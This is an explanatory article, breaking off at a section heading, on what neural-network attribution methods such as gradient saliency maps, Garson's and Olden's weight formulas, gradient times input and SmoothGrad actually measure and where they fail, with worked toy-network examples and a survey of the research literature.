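# What saliency maps, relevance propagation, LIME and RISE measure, and where they fail as explanations of neural networks

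## What an attribution is

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining single predictions of a trained machine-learning model. They give each part of the input (each pixel of a photograph, each word of a review, each entry in a patient's record) a score for how much it mattered to the output. For images, people usually draw the scores as a coloured overlay, called a heatmap or saliency map. The best-known methods, published between 2013 and 2018, are saliency maps made from gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). One purpose of these methods was to check what a model bases its predictions on. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting artefacts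 in its data, which the accuracy figure alone will not reveal.

### A small network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

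Take a toy network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- cat = h₁ + 2h₂
- dog = 2h₂ + 1

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, because x₂ − x₁ is negative. The cat score is then 3 and the dog score is 1. These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which gives about 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog.

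The gradient of the cat logit is a list of slopes, one per input, that measure how fast the logit changes as that input changes and the other stays fixed. We compute each slope by multiplying the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path from that input to the logit, then adding the products. A ReLU has slope 1 when its unit is on and 0 when it is off. At (2, 1), only h₁ is on, so the slopes are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

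If the input changes to (1, 3), h₁ turns off, h₂ turns on, and the slopes become −2 and 2. Both slopes have switched sign, although no weight has changed. This could not happen in a linear model. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) notes that a linear model's coefficients already serve as an attribution for every input at once. In a network, the effect of an input variable depends on which units are on, so most attribution methods work on one input at a time.

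### The definition

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the formal definition that much later work follows. Let F be the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input and x′ a second input, the baseline. An attribution of the prediction F(x) relative to x′ is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ. An attribution therefore depends on the model, the input and, for many methods, a baseline, though the plain gradient doesn't use one.

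Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When we call something a cause, we compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The absence of a pixel has no obvious meaning, so we have to choose what represents it. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, because the prediction there is close to neutral.

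The choice of baseline can change the result completely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where two baselines give different attributions, each correct for its own comparison. With the baseline (0, 0), two standard methods split the credit equally between the features. With (1, 0), x₂ receives all the credit because it is the only feature that differs from the baseline.

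An attribution also depends on which output it explains. Sundararajan and colleagues let F range from 0 to 1, as a probability does, whereas Sarpong and Commey use the logit of one class. Softmax computes each class's probability from the logits of all the classes, so a pixel can raise the probability of "cat" by lowering the logit for "dog", without changing the logit for "cat".

"Attribution" and "local" are each used in more than one sense. Some researchers use "attribution" for scores given to training examples or internal parts of a network, as well as to input features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that all three kinds rest on the same techniques. "Local" usually describes a score for one input, and "global" a score for the model as a whole. But in *Towards better understanding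 of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use "local" for the effect of tiny changes to the input and "global" for the contribution measured against a baseline.

The definition is weak because it leaves "contribution" undefined. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) say so many methods compete because there is no agreement on what contribution means. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) are harsher in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that many methods are just algorithms, designed without first stating the problem, so the method ends up defining the problem it is supposed to solve.

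### Four questions a score might answer

Someone looking at a heatmap may want to know any of four things about a feature: how the output changes if the feature changes slightly, how the output changes if the feature is removed, what share of the output the feature accounts for, and whether the feature carries information about the real-world target the model is meant to predict. For the toy network at (2, 1), with zero standing for absence, three of these questions have different answers.

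| What the score measures | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the cat logit | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Drop in the cat logit when the input is set to zero | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Share of the cat logit, measured from zero | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The slopes describe how small changes to the input affect the output. Montavon and colleagues note that, for a network that detects cars, a score based on slopes explains what makes an image "more/less a car", while most people want to know what makes it a car.

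The removal score of an input is the drop in the cat logit when that input is set to zero. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the logit from 3 to 2, so its score is 1. Setting x₂ to zero instead raises the logit from 3 to 4, so its score is −1.

Each share is a slope multiplied by the value of its input. This is valid here because the same units stay on all the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The shares add up to 3, the whole logit, and the logit at the baseline is zero. This property, that the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, is called completeness, and the removal scores lack it.

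x₁ counts for 4 by one measure and 1 by the other because removing it switches on h₂, which offsets part of the resulting drop in the logit. An engineer worried about a missing input wants the 1, while someone dividing up the credit for the current logit wants the 4.

Slopes and shares can rank inputs differently even in a linear model, where removal and share agree. Ancona and colleagues imagine capital after ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The smaller investment has a much larger slope, so the next dollar should go there. But the larger investment has the larger share, because it contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the smaller one contributes 10,000.

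Whether a feature carries information about the target is a different question, which can't be answered from the network without the data. Haufe and colleagues give a simple example. Let x₁ be the target minus a disturbance, and let x₂ be the disturbance itself, which is independent of the target. The best model adds the two. If the target is 5 and the disturbance is 2, then x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the output is 5, of which x₂ contributes two fifths. Yet x₂ alone carries no information about the target. A feature like this, which helps the model only by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor. Age can be a suppressor in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model corrects for age.

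Haufe and colleagues propose that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association between the feature and the target, and they list gradients, relevance propagation and LIME among the methods that break this rule. They also doubt whether a model that adds x₁ and x₂ "uses" x₂ at all, since a change in the disturbance moves the two inputs in opposite directions and leaves the output unchanged. That seems too strong. Replacing x₂ with zero lowers the output from 5 to 3, so the model does need x₂. The score correctly describes the model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the disease.

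An attribution method can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model of death within five years. The model's inputs included age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They scored the features with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added. Calculating that effect requires filling in values for the features not yet added. When they filled these in without regard to the features already added, body mass index scored zero, as it should for a model with no access to it. When they used values that tend to occur with those of the features already added, body mass index received credit because it is correlated with features that the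 model does use.

Chen and colleagues call the former scores true to the model and the latter true to the data. In their test on loan applicants, resetting the features that ranked highest under the model-based scores cut the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those that ranked highest under the data-based scores. In their simulated drug study, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the data-based scores recovered more of the 40. So neither kind of score is better in general, and a heatmap is hard to use without a stated question.

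### The label "activation-based"

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) class many of these methods as activation-based. They write that early research on the inner workings of networks explored the weights, whereas "activation-based approaches dominate contemporary research". They cite as examples the papers behind RISE, LIME and gradient saliency maps, along with the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues. They propose a type of layer, the bilinear layer, whose weights one can analyse without running any input through the network.

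The label fits these methods badly if taken literally. LIME and RISE alter the input and record the output, so they would also work on a decision tree, which has no activations. A gradient is a derivative that depends on the weights as much as on the activations. In the toy network, the activations determined which path was open, and the weights set the slope along it. Only relevance propagation and DeepLIFT redistribute a quantity backwards from unit to unit according to the activations, and they also use the weights at every step. *Playing the network backward*, a 2026 paper on attribution, separates LIME from the backward methods for these reasons. Montavon and colleagues say they seek a functional understanding of a model's behaviour from outside, without trying to work out its internal mechanism.

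In computer vision, the phrase has a narrower meaning. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) uses it only for class activation mapping, a family of techniques that build a coarse heatmap from the activations of a chosen layer. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) uses it the same way and classifies LIME as a perturbation method.

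All the methods on Pearce and colleagues' list produce results that hold for particular inputs. The same is true of sparse dictionary learning, another technique they count as activation-based, which breaks down the activations from a large collection of inputs into recurring patterns. A fact about the weights would hold for any input, but an attribution for one input may not hold for another. For example, a small increase in x₁ raises the cat logit at (2, 1) and lowers it at (1, 3).

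### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

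An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. Users would soon learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, so they would do better with the highlights than without them. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

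People therefore cannot check faithfulness by looking at a map. They would need to know how the model worked, and then they would not need the map. Ancona and colleagues compared two methods on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while a method that blanks out one pixel at a time did not. The empty middle seems a sensible clue for a zero, so a viewer might prefer integrated gradients. But when the researchers deleted pixels in order of score, those ranked highest by the one-at-a-time method had the larger effect at first. After about 20 deletions, the order reversed. The researchers interpret this to mean that the one-at-a-time method captures the effect of pixels in isolation, while integrated gradients captures their joint effect. Looking at the two maps would not have revealed this difference.

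A strange map does not prove that the method is bad. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, in which the method assigns some of the credit to the leaf. The method may have erred, or the network may rely on leaves to recognise butterflies.

An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think collecting such counterexamples is unproductive, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can vary with the task and the model. Anyone with the network can print out every number in the calculation, but researchers lack an agreed description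 of the model's "reasoning" to compare a map against.

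## Reading the weights, and why researchers turned to inputs

A network's weights and biases hold what it has learned, so they are an obvious place to look for an explanation. Ecologists were among those who tried this. From the mid-1990s, they trained small networks to predict things like fish abundance or nest sites from habitat variables, and wanted to know which variables mattered.

### Weight diagrams and importance formulas

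The simplest method was to draw the network. In a neural interpretation diagram, each connection is a line whose thickness shows the size of the weight, with black for positive weights and grey for negative ones. In *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan recommend these diagrams for small models but consider those with 20 or more variables too complicated to give any insight.

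A randomisation test can identify lines to remove. The researcher shuffles the target values, which destroys any real relationship with the inputs, then trains a new network and multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output. Repeating this many times shows how large these products get by chance. The researcher can then remove the lines for connections in the real network whose products are no larger.

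Other researchers reduced the diagram to one number per input. G. David Garson published the best-known formula in 1991. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from hidden unit j to a single output. Garson's algorithm ignores signs. It computes each input's share of each hidden unit, adds up the shares and scales the results so that they sum to 1:

- sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ|wₖⱼvⱼ|
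- Garsonᵢ = Σⱼsᵢⱼ / ΣₖΣⱼsₖⱼ

The output weight vⱼ is in both the numerator and the denominator of the first formula, so it cancels, as the chemistry paper *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* shows. Garson's number is therefore the input's average share of the weight entering a hidden unit, and a hidden unit with almost no influence on the output counts as much as any other. Some descriptions of the algorithm, such as the one in *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), omit the first division and scale the products only at the end, so the output weights do affect the result.

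The ecologist Julian Olden and his colleagues proposed a simpler formula in the early 2000s. It keeps the signs and leaves out the scaling:

- Oldenᵢ = Σⱼwᵢⱼvⱼ

The connection weights formula keeps the signs of the weights, so a positive path and a negative path from the same input can cancel. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* states that this formula also works with several hidden layers, whereas Garson's was designed for only one.

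### A worked example

A network might have two inputs, A and B, and two hidden units whose output weights are 1 and −1. Input A has a weight of 2 to each hidden unit. Input B has a weight of 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

In the first hidden unit, A's share is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. In the second, A's share is 1 and B's is 0. The totals are 5/3 and 1/3, so Garson's algorithm gives A about 83% and B about 17%. Olden's formula gives A a score of 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0, and B a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1.

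Suppose first that the hidden units are linear, meaning they pass on their totals unchanged, and there are no biases. The output is (2A + B) − 2A = B. Olden's formula is exactly right, while Garson's algorithm gives most of the credit to A, which has no effect. Olden's formula is also right for linear networks in general. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that with linear activation functions, each feature's contribution follows directly from the weights.

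If both hidden units are now ReLUs and the second has a bias of −10, the second unit stays off while A is between 0 and 5, because its total input, 2A − 10, is never positive. With B at zero or more, the output is then 2A + B. Olden's formula still gives A a score of zero, although the output now rises twice as fast with A as with B. If A rises above 5, the second unit turns on and the output becomes (2A + B) − (2A − 10) = B + 10, so A again has no effect.

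| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | 83% | 17% |
| Olden's formula | 0 | 1 |
| True slope, linear units | 0 | 1 |
| True slope, ReLUs, A below 5 | 2 | 1 |
| True slope, ReLUs, A above 5 | 0 | 1 |

Neither formula includes the bias or the activation function, so each gives the same result for both networks. No single number could correctly describe A's effect in the ReLU network, because that effect depends on A's value.

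The size of a weight can also be arbitrary. Özesmi and colleagues describe another measure, which divides the sum of an input's squared weights by the sum for all inputs. In the example, A scores 8/9, or 89%. But we can double the second hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its output weight without changing what the network computes, because a ReLU's output doubles when its total doubles. A's score then rises to 20/21, or 95%, and one line in the diagram gets thicker. Garson's formula avoids this problem by working with shares, and Olden's avoids it by multiplying the weights along each path.

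### How well the formulas worked

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested several methods on simulated data, for which they knew each variable's true importance. The average similarity between the true ranking and the method's ranking was 0.92 for Olden's formula and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, which ecologists used most, did worst.

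This is good evidence for keeping the signs. But the simulation tested whether the scores recovered the importance of variables in the data, not whether they showed how a particular network uses those variables. Keeping the signs also doesn't help with a variable like A, which has an effect only some of the time.

Real data rarely come with a true ranking to check against. In *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting*, Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021) applied both formulas to a ReLU network that forecasts radon levels in an underground physics laboratory in the Pyrenees. The network had 55 hidden units and used the 12 previous weekly values. Both formulas ranked the most recent week first, which is plausible because the forecasts looked much like the previous week's value. Repeating that value gave a root-mean-square error of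 11.42, against 10.51 for the network. For the older weeks, Olden's scores fell faster than Garson's, and the study had no independent measure of which was right.

Doubts about reading weights are older than either formula. In *Skeletonization*, a paper from the end of the 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky wrote that if you open up a network, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They gave several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may have little effect. Its effects on other units may cancel out. The receiving units may be close to saturation, so that more input hardly changes them, or they may have only weak connections onward. A unit whose activation barely varies does no more than a bias would.

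Mozer and Smolensky also trained a network with four inputs and one hidden unit on data in which the first input matched the target perfectly and the other three had correlations with it of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input, yet the average weights over 100 training runs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which follow the correlations. Removing the first input increased the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others increased it by close to zero. The weights correctly reflected that the second input reached the hidden unit with more than a third of the strength of the first, but that input made almost no difference to whether the network got the answer right. Even in a linear model, a large weight may serve only to cancel noise in another feature.

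### Why depth makes this worse

The slopes of a ReLU network depend on which units are on, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The worked example needed only two combinations, but a large network has too many to list.

The number of paths also grows quickly. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths from each input to each output, and their effects can reinforce or cancel one another. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, show that multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding up the products gives an upper limit on the slope that holds for every input, provided that no activation function has a slope above 1. For input A in the example, the limit is 4, while the true slope is 2 or 0. Because the limit ignores cancellation, it tends to become less informative as the number of paths grows.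 Tamás Gedeon extended the weight formulas to deeper networks in 1997 by considering only the weights up to the second hidden layer. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, note that even this method can be slow for large networks.

Weights are also harder to interpret deeper in a network. In an ecologist's network, a first-layer weight connects a named input, such as water temperature, to a hidden unit. A deeper weight connects one unnamed unit to another, and its size means little unless we know what those units respond to.

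The first-layer weights of AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, are easy to understand because each one multiplies a known colour at a known position. The layer has 96 filters, each an 11-by-11-pixel grid of weights that the network slides across the image. Each grid has separate weights for red, green and blue, so it can be printed as a small colour picture. Many of these pictures look like stripes at a particular angle, and others look like blobs of colour.

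The same method fails at the second layer. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that the channels there no longer represent colours, and that the nonlinear functions between layers can make such pictures misleading. The first-layer pictures show about 35,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the 60 million parameters that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report for the whole network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of the AlexNet paper.

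One remedy is to show each hidden weight with images of what the two units it connects respond to, as Chelsea Voss and colleagues did in 2021. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that those images can also be hard to interpret, so the difficulty shifts from interpreting weights to interpreting features.

### Why this prediction, for this image?

AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin, leaving researchers with a very accurate model they could not explain. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, calls this an earthquake for the field. Earlier interpretable models used a simple calculation to connect meaningful variables, such as age or heart rate, to the output. AlexNet's calculation was long, and its inputs were pixels, which mean little on their own.

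With images, it was less useful to ask how much each input matters in general. An ecologist can ask this about water temperature because it is the same variable in every record, but the pixel in row 40, column 90 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next. Discussing scores for a whole model, Koenen and Wright (2023) note in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that a pixel's importance depends on the pixels around it, which differ from image to image. Even a perfect version of Garson's algorithm would therefore have been of little use. The new question, in Koenen and Wright's words, was "Why did a network make a certain prediction?"

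Explaining individual predictions could expose a fault that was not visible in the accuracy figure. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a study in which explanations for images labelled "chocolate sauce" highlighted the spoon. Many of the ImageNet photographs with that label contained spoons. A spoon can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a fixed list of important pixels would not have revealed the problem.

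Two early answers came within about two years of AlexNet. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square and recorded how the class score changed. Bau recalls that the results were surprising, since it had been far from clear that a dog classifier would depend on one small part of a picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, December 2013) used the gradient of the class score to compute a saliency map "specific to a given image and class". It also generated an image that maximised a class score, to show what the network had learned about that class as a whole, so researchers were still studying the model as well as its single predictions.

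### Two lines of work

Two methods that score inputs, gradient saliency maps (2013) and LIME (2016), predate the papers that Pearce and colleagues cite as early work on weights, which date from 2017 to 2021. Their contrast between early and contemporary research comes close to describing a single shift from reading weights to scoring inputs, which these dates don't support. The 2017 paper generated images that strongly activate a unit, which isn't really a way of reading weights. Researchers returned to the weights of large image classifiers mainly in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues traced how a network's weights combine simple detectors, such as those for curves, into more complex ones. They called these structures circuits.

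Scoring inputs also predates AlexNet. Mozer and Smolensky had already measured the effect of removing a unit, estimating it from a derivative to save time. In 1991, the year of Garson's algorithm, Klimasauskas explained a single credit decision in *Neural Nets Tell Why*. In his example, a network gives an applicant a score of 0.3, and any score below 0.5 means refusal. Raising the applicant's income by 10% lifts the score to 0.6, while cutting expenses by 10% lifts it only to 0.4, and owning a home instead of renting changes it by 0.01. Low income is therefore the main reason for the refusal. Klimasauskas warned that home ownership might matter most for another applicant.

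Even the term "saliency map" was in use for neural networks by 1995. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 brain scans of eight people to predict how fast their eyes were moving. They defined the saliency of each point in the brain as the change in the network's error when that point was removed from the input. The largest cluster of high scores lay in the visual cortex. Their maps described the whole set of scans, whereas each of the 2013 maps described a single image.

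| Period | Mainly from the weights | By running, altering or differentiating the network on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| To 1991 | Garson's algorithm | Removing units (Mozer and Smolensky); changing one applicant's data (Klimasauskas) |
| 1995–2004 | Weight diagrams; Olden's formula | Saliency maps of brain scans (Mørch and colleagues); partial derivatives |
| 2012–2018 | AlexNet's filters; interactions between features (Tsang and colleagues) | Grey squares; gradient saliency maps (Simonyan and colleagues); LIME; RISE |
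| 2020–2024 | Circuits; bilinear layers (Pearce and colleagues) | Sparse dictionary learning |

For example, in 2017, the year after LIME, Tsang and colleagues searched the weights for interactions, in which two or more features have a joint effect that is not just the sum of their separate effects. Such an effect can arise only if the features feed into a common hidden unit with a nonlinear activation function. They therefore scored each group of features by the size of its weights into a first-layer unit, multiplied by a measure of that unit's influence on the output. They took the idea for the influence measure from Garson's algorithm. Their method detected interactions as well as or better than the leading alternatives.

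Pearce and colleagues' account better fits mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computation inside a network. There, studies of circuits in 2020 and 2021 did come before the wave of work on sparse dictionary learning in 2023 and 2024. For image classifiers as a whole, the change after 2012 was one of emphasis. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues write that the plain gradient map is the most common way to interpret deep networks, and they attribute this to its simplicity.

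## Gradients measure sensitivity at one point

### The saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier. Its score for a class is S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written as a long list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot to the score. A deep network has no such list, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

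- S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and w is the gradient. The saliency map takes three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every pixel value. This takes one backward pass through the network.
3. Drop the signs. A pixel in a colour image has three slopes, for red, green and blue, so keep the largest.

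Each number in the map is therefore the size of a slope, which measures how fast the logit changes when one colour value of one pixel changes slightly. It doesn't measure the pixel's share of the logit or the effect of deleting the pixel. For the toy network at (2, 1), the map shows 2 and 1, so a viewer can't tell that increasing x₂ lowers the cat logit.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) reports that dropping the gradients' signs gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, possibly because the sign depends on the context. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one are both balls, but their gradients have opposite signs. The sign is informative for MNIST's handwritten digits, which are always white on black. *SmoothGrad* also caps the top 1% of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

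Simonyan and colleagues expected the steepest slopes to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They used the map as the starting point for a segmentation program and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This is respectable for a network trained only on labels, without boxes. But the segmentation program contributed to this result by spreading the highlighted area to pixels of similar colour, and locating the object doesn't establish which pixels the network relied on.

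### Multiplying by the input

A slope doesn't reflect how much of a feature is present. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For the toy network at (2, 1), gradient times input gives 4 and −1, the shares from the earlier table. The 4 is a poor estimate of the effect of removing x₁ alone, which lowers the cat logit by only 1.

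The two scores add up to the cat logit, 3. This is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that gradient times input is complete only for linear models. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the scores sum to the output. Most real networks have biases, which generally break this equality.

Smilkov and colleagues point out that the multiplication also means a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, however steep its slope. If the network receives black as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Sharp edges in the photograph can also reappear in the map where the gradient has no edge, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

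### Saturation

A standard example, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) credits to Sundararajan and colleagues, has a single input:

- f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both the saliency map and gradient times input give x a score of 0. Yet x is the only input, and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The gradient correctly shows that small changes to x have no effect at this point, but it doesn't show whether x mattered to the output.

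An inactive ReLU causes the same problem. At (2, 1), the toy network's second hidden unit is off, so both slopes of the dog logit are 0 and its map is blank. But x₁ keeps that unit off, and setting x₁ to 0 would raise the dog logit from 1 to 3.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured saturation in Inception, an image classifier from Google. It scaled 30 ImageNet photographs towards black and compared the network's activations with those for the original images. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance between the two sets of activations was below 0.01 once the image had more than 60% of its original brightness. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, but the ordinary distance between them also levelled off. Much of the layer's response to the image therefore develops at low brightness, and a gradient taken at full brightness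 doesn't measure it.

Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA, while their method, DeepLIFT, found both. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a baseline input, so it can assign importance where the gradient is zero.

### Fine wiggles and SmoothGrad

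The opposite problem is a slope that is large but means little. Consider

- f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

This function never differs from x by more than 0.01, so its graph looks like a straight line. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which goes from −9 to 11 and back about every 0.006 units. At x = 0 the slope is 11. Extending a line with that slope to x = 1 gives an output of 11, but the true value is 1.008. If x is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is more than half of one cycle.

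Smilkov and colleagues looked for such fluctuations in Inception. They gradually added noise to an image, keeping it too faint for a person to see, and tracked the slopes for one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes changed sharply, even relative to the largest slope in the map. They suggested that fluctuations like these cause much of the speckle in saliency maps, but acknowledged that the scattered pixels might instead be central to the network's decision.

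Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

- SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye because they had no correct map for comparison.

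On the wiggly function, noise with σ = 0.1 brings the average slope close to 1, the trend a person would see. But the individual slopes vary so much that an average over 50 noisy copies is typically off by about 1, as much as the slope itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 copies. SmoothGrad also does little to fix saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.4 gives an average slope of only 0.006, because few of the noisy inputs fall below 1, where the function rises.

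Sarpong and Commey explain that, with enough copies, the average is the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the original model's average output over noisy versions of x. This holds only if the slopes keep their signs. If a version of SmoothGrad takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any blurred model. For the wiggly function, averaging absolute values gives about 6.4 instead of 1, so it mostly measures the wiggles that SmoothGrad was meant to remove.

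In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) argue that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They write SmoothGrad as the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ, and find no smoothing term in the formula. But blurring a smooth function with Gaussian noise produces exactly this kind of series, so the series itself describes the smoothing. The derivation also assumes that the function has several derivatives. In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives of the logit are zero wherever they exist, so the series would imply that noise has no effect.

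### A shift that leaves every probability unchanged

Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the logit rather than the probability. They made the same choice when generating images that maximise a class score, and explained there that a probability can also rise because the logits of other classes fall.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) showed that a saliency map made from logit gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing the network's predictions. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities, and the loss that training minimises, unchanged. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit, and g can be any function.

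For example, adding 5x₂ to both logits of the toy network leaves its predictions the same on every input. At (2, 1), the probability of cat is still 0.88, but the slopes of the cat logit change from 2 and −1 to 2 and 4, so the map now ranks x₂ first.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a large image classifier. After the change, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image's class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

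One solution is to use the gradients of the probabilities, which the shift does not affect, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out. With two classes, the gradient of the cat probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. For the toy network at (2, 1), this gives slopes of about 0.21 and −0.10, with or without the added function. But p(1 − p) approaches zero as the network becomes confident, so the probability saturates. The gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit avoids both problems, but it measures only how each input affects the cat score relative to the dog score.

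The gradients of the logits often resemble the object in the picture, which is surprising if training doesn't determine them. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. The gradient of the cat logit would then show which changes make an image more like other pictures of cats, and these may differ from what the network uses to tell cats from dogs. To test this, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulled the logits towards the real distribution of images. The maps became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pulling the logits the other way made the maps worse. The experiment shows that this alignment affects the maps, but it is still a conjecture that ordinary training produces it by accident.

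### Maps that change when the prediction doesn't

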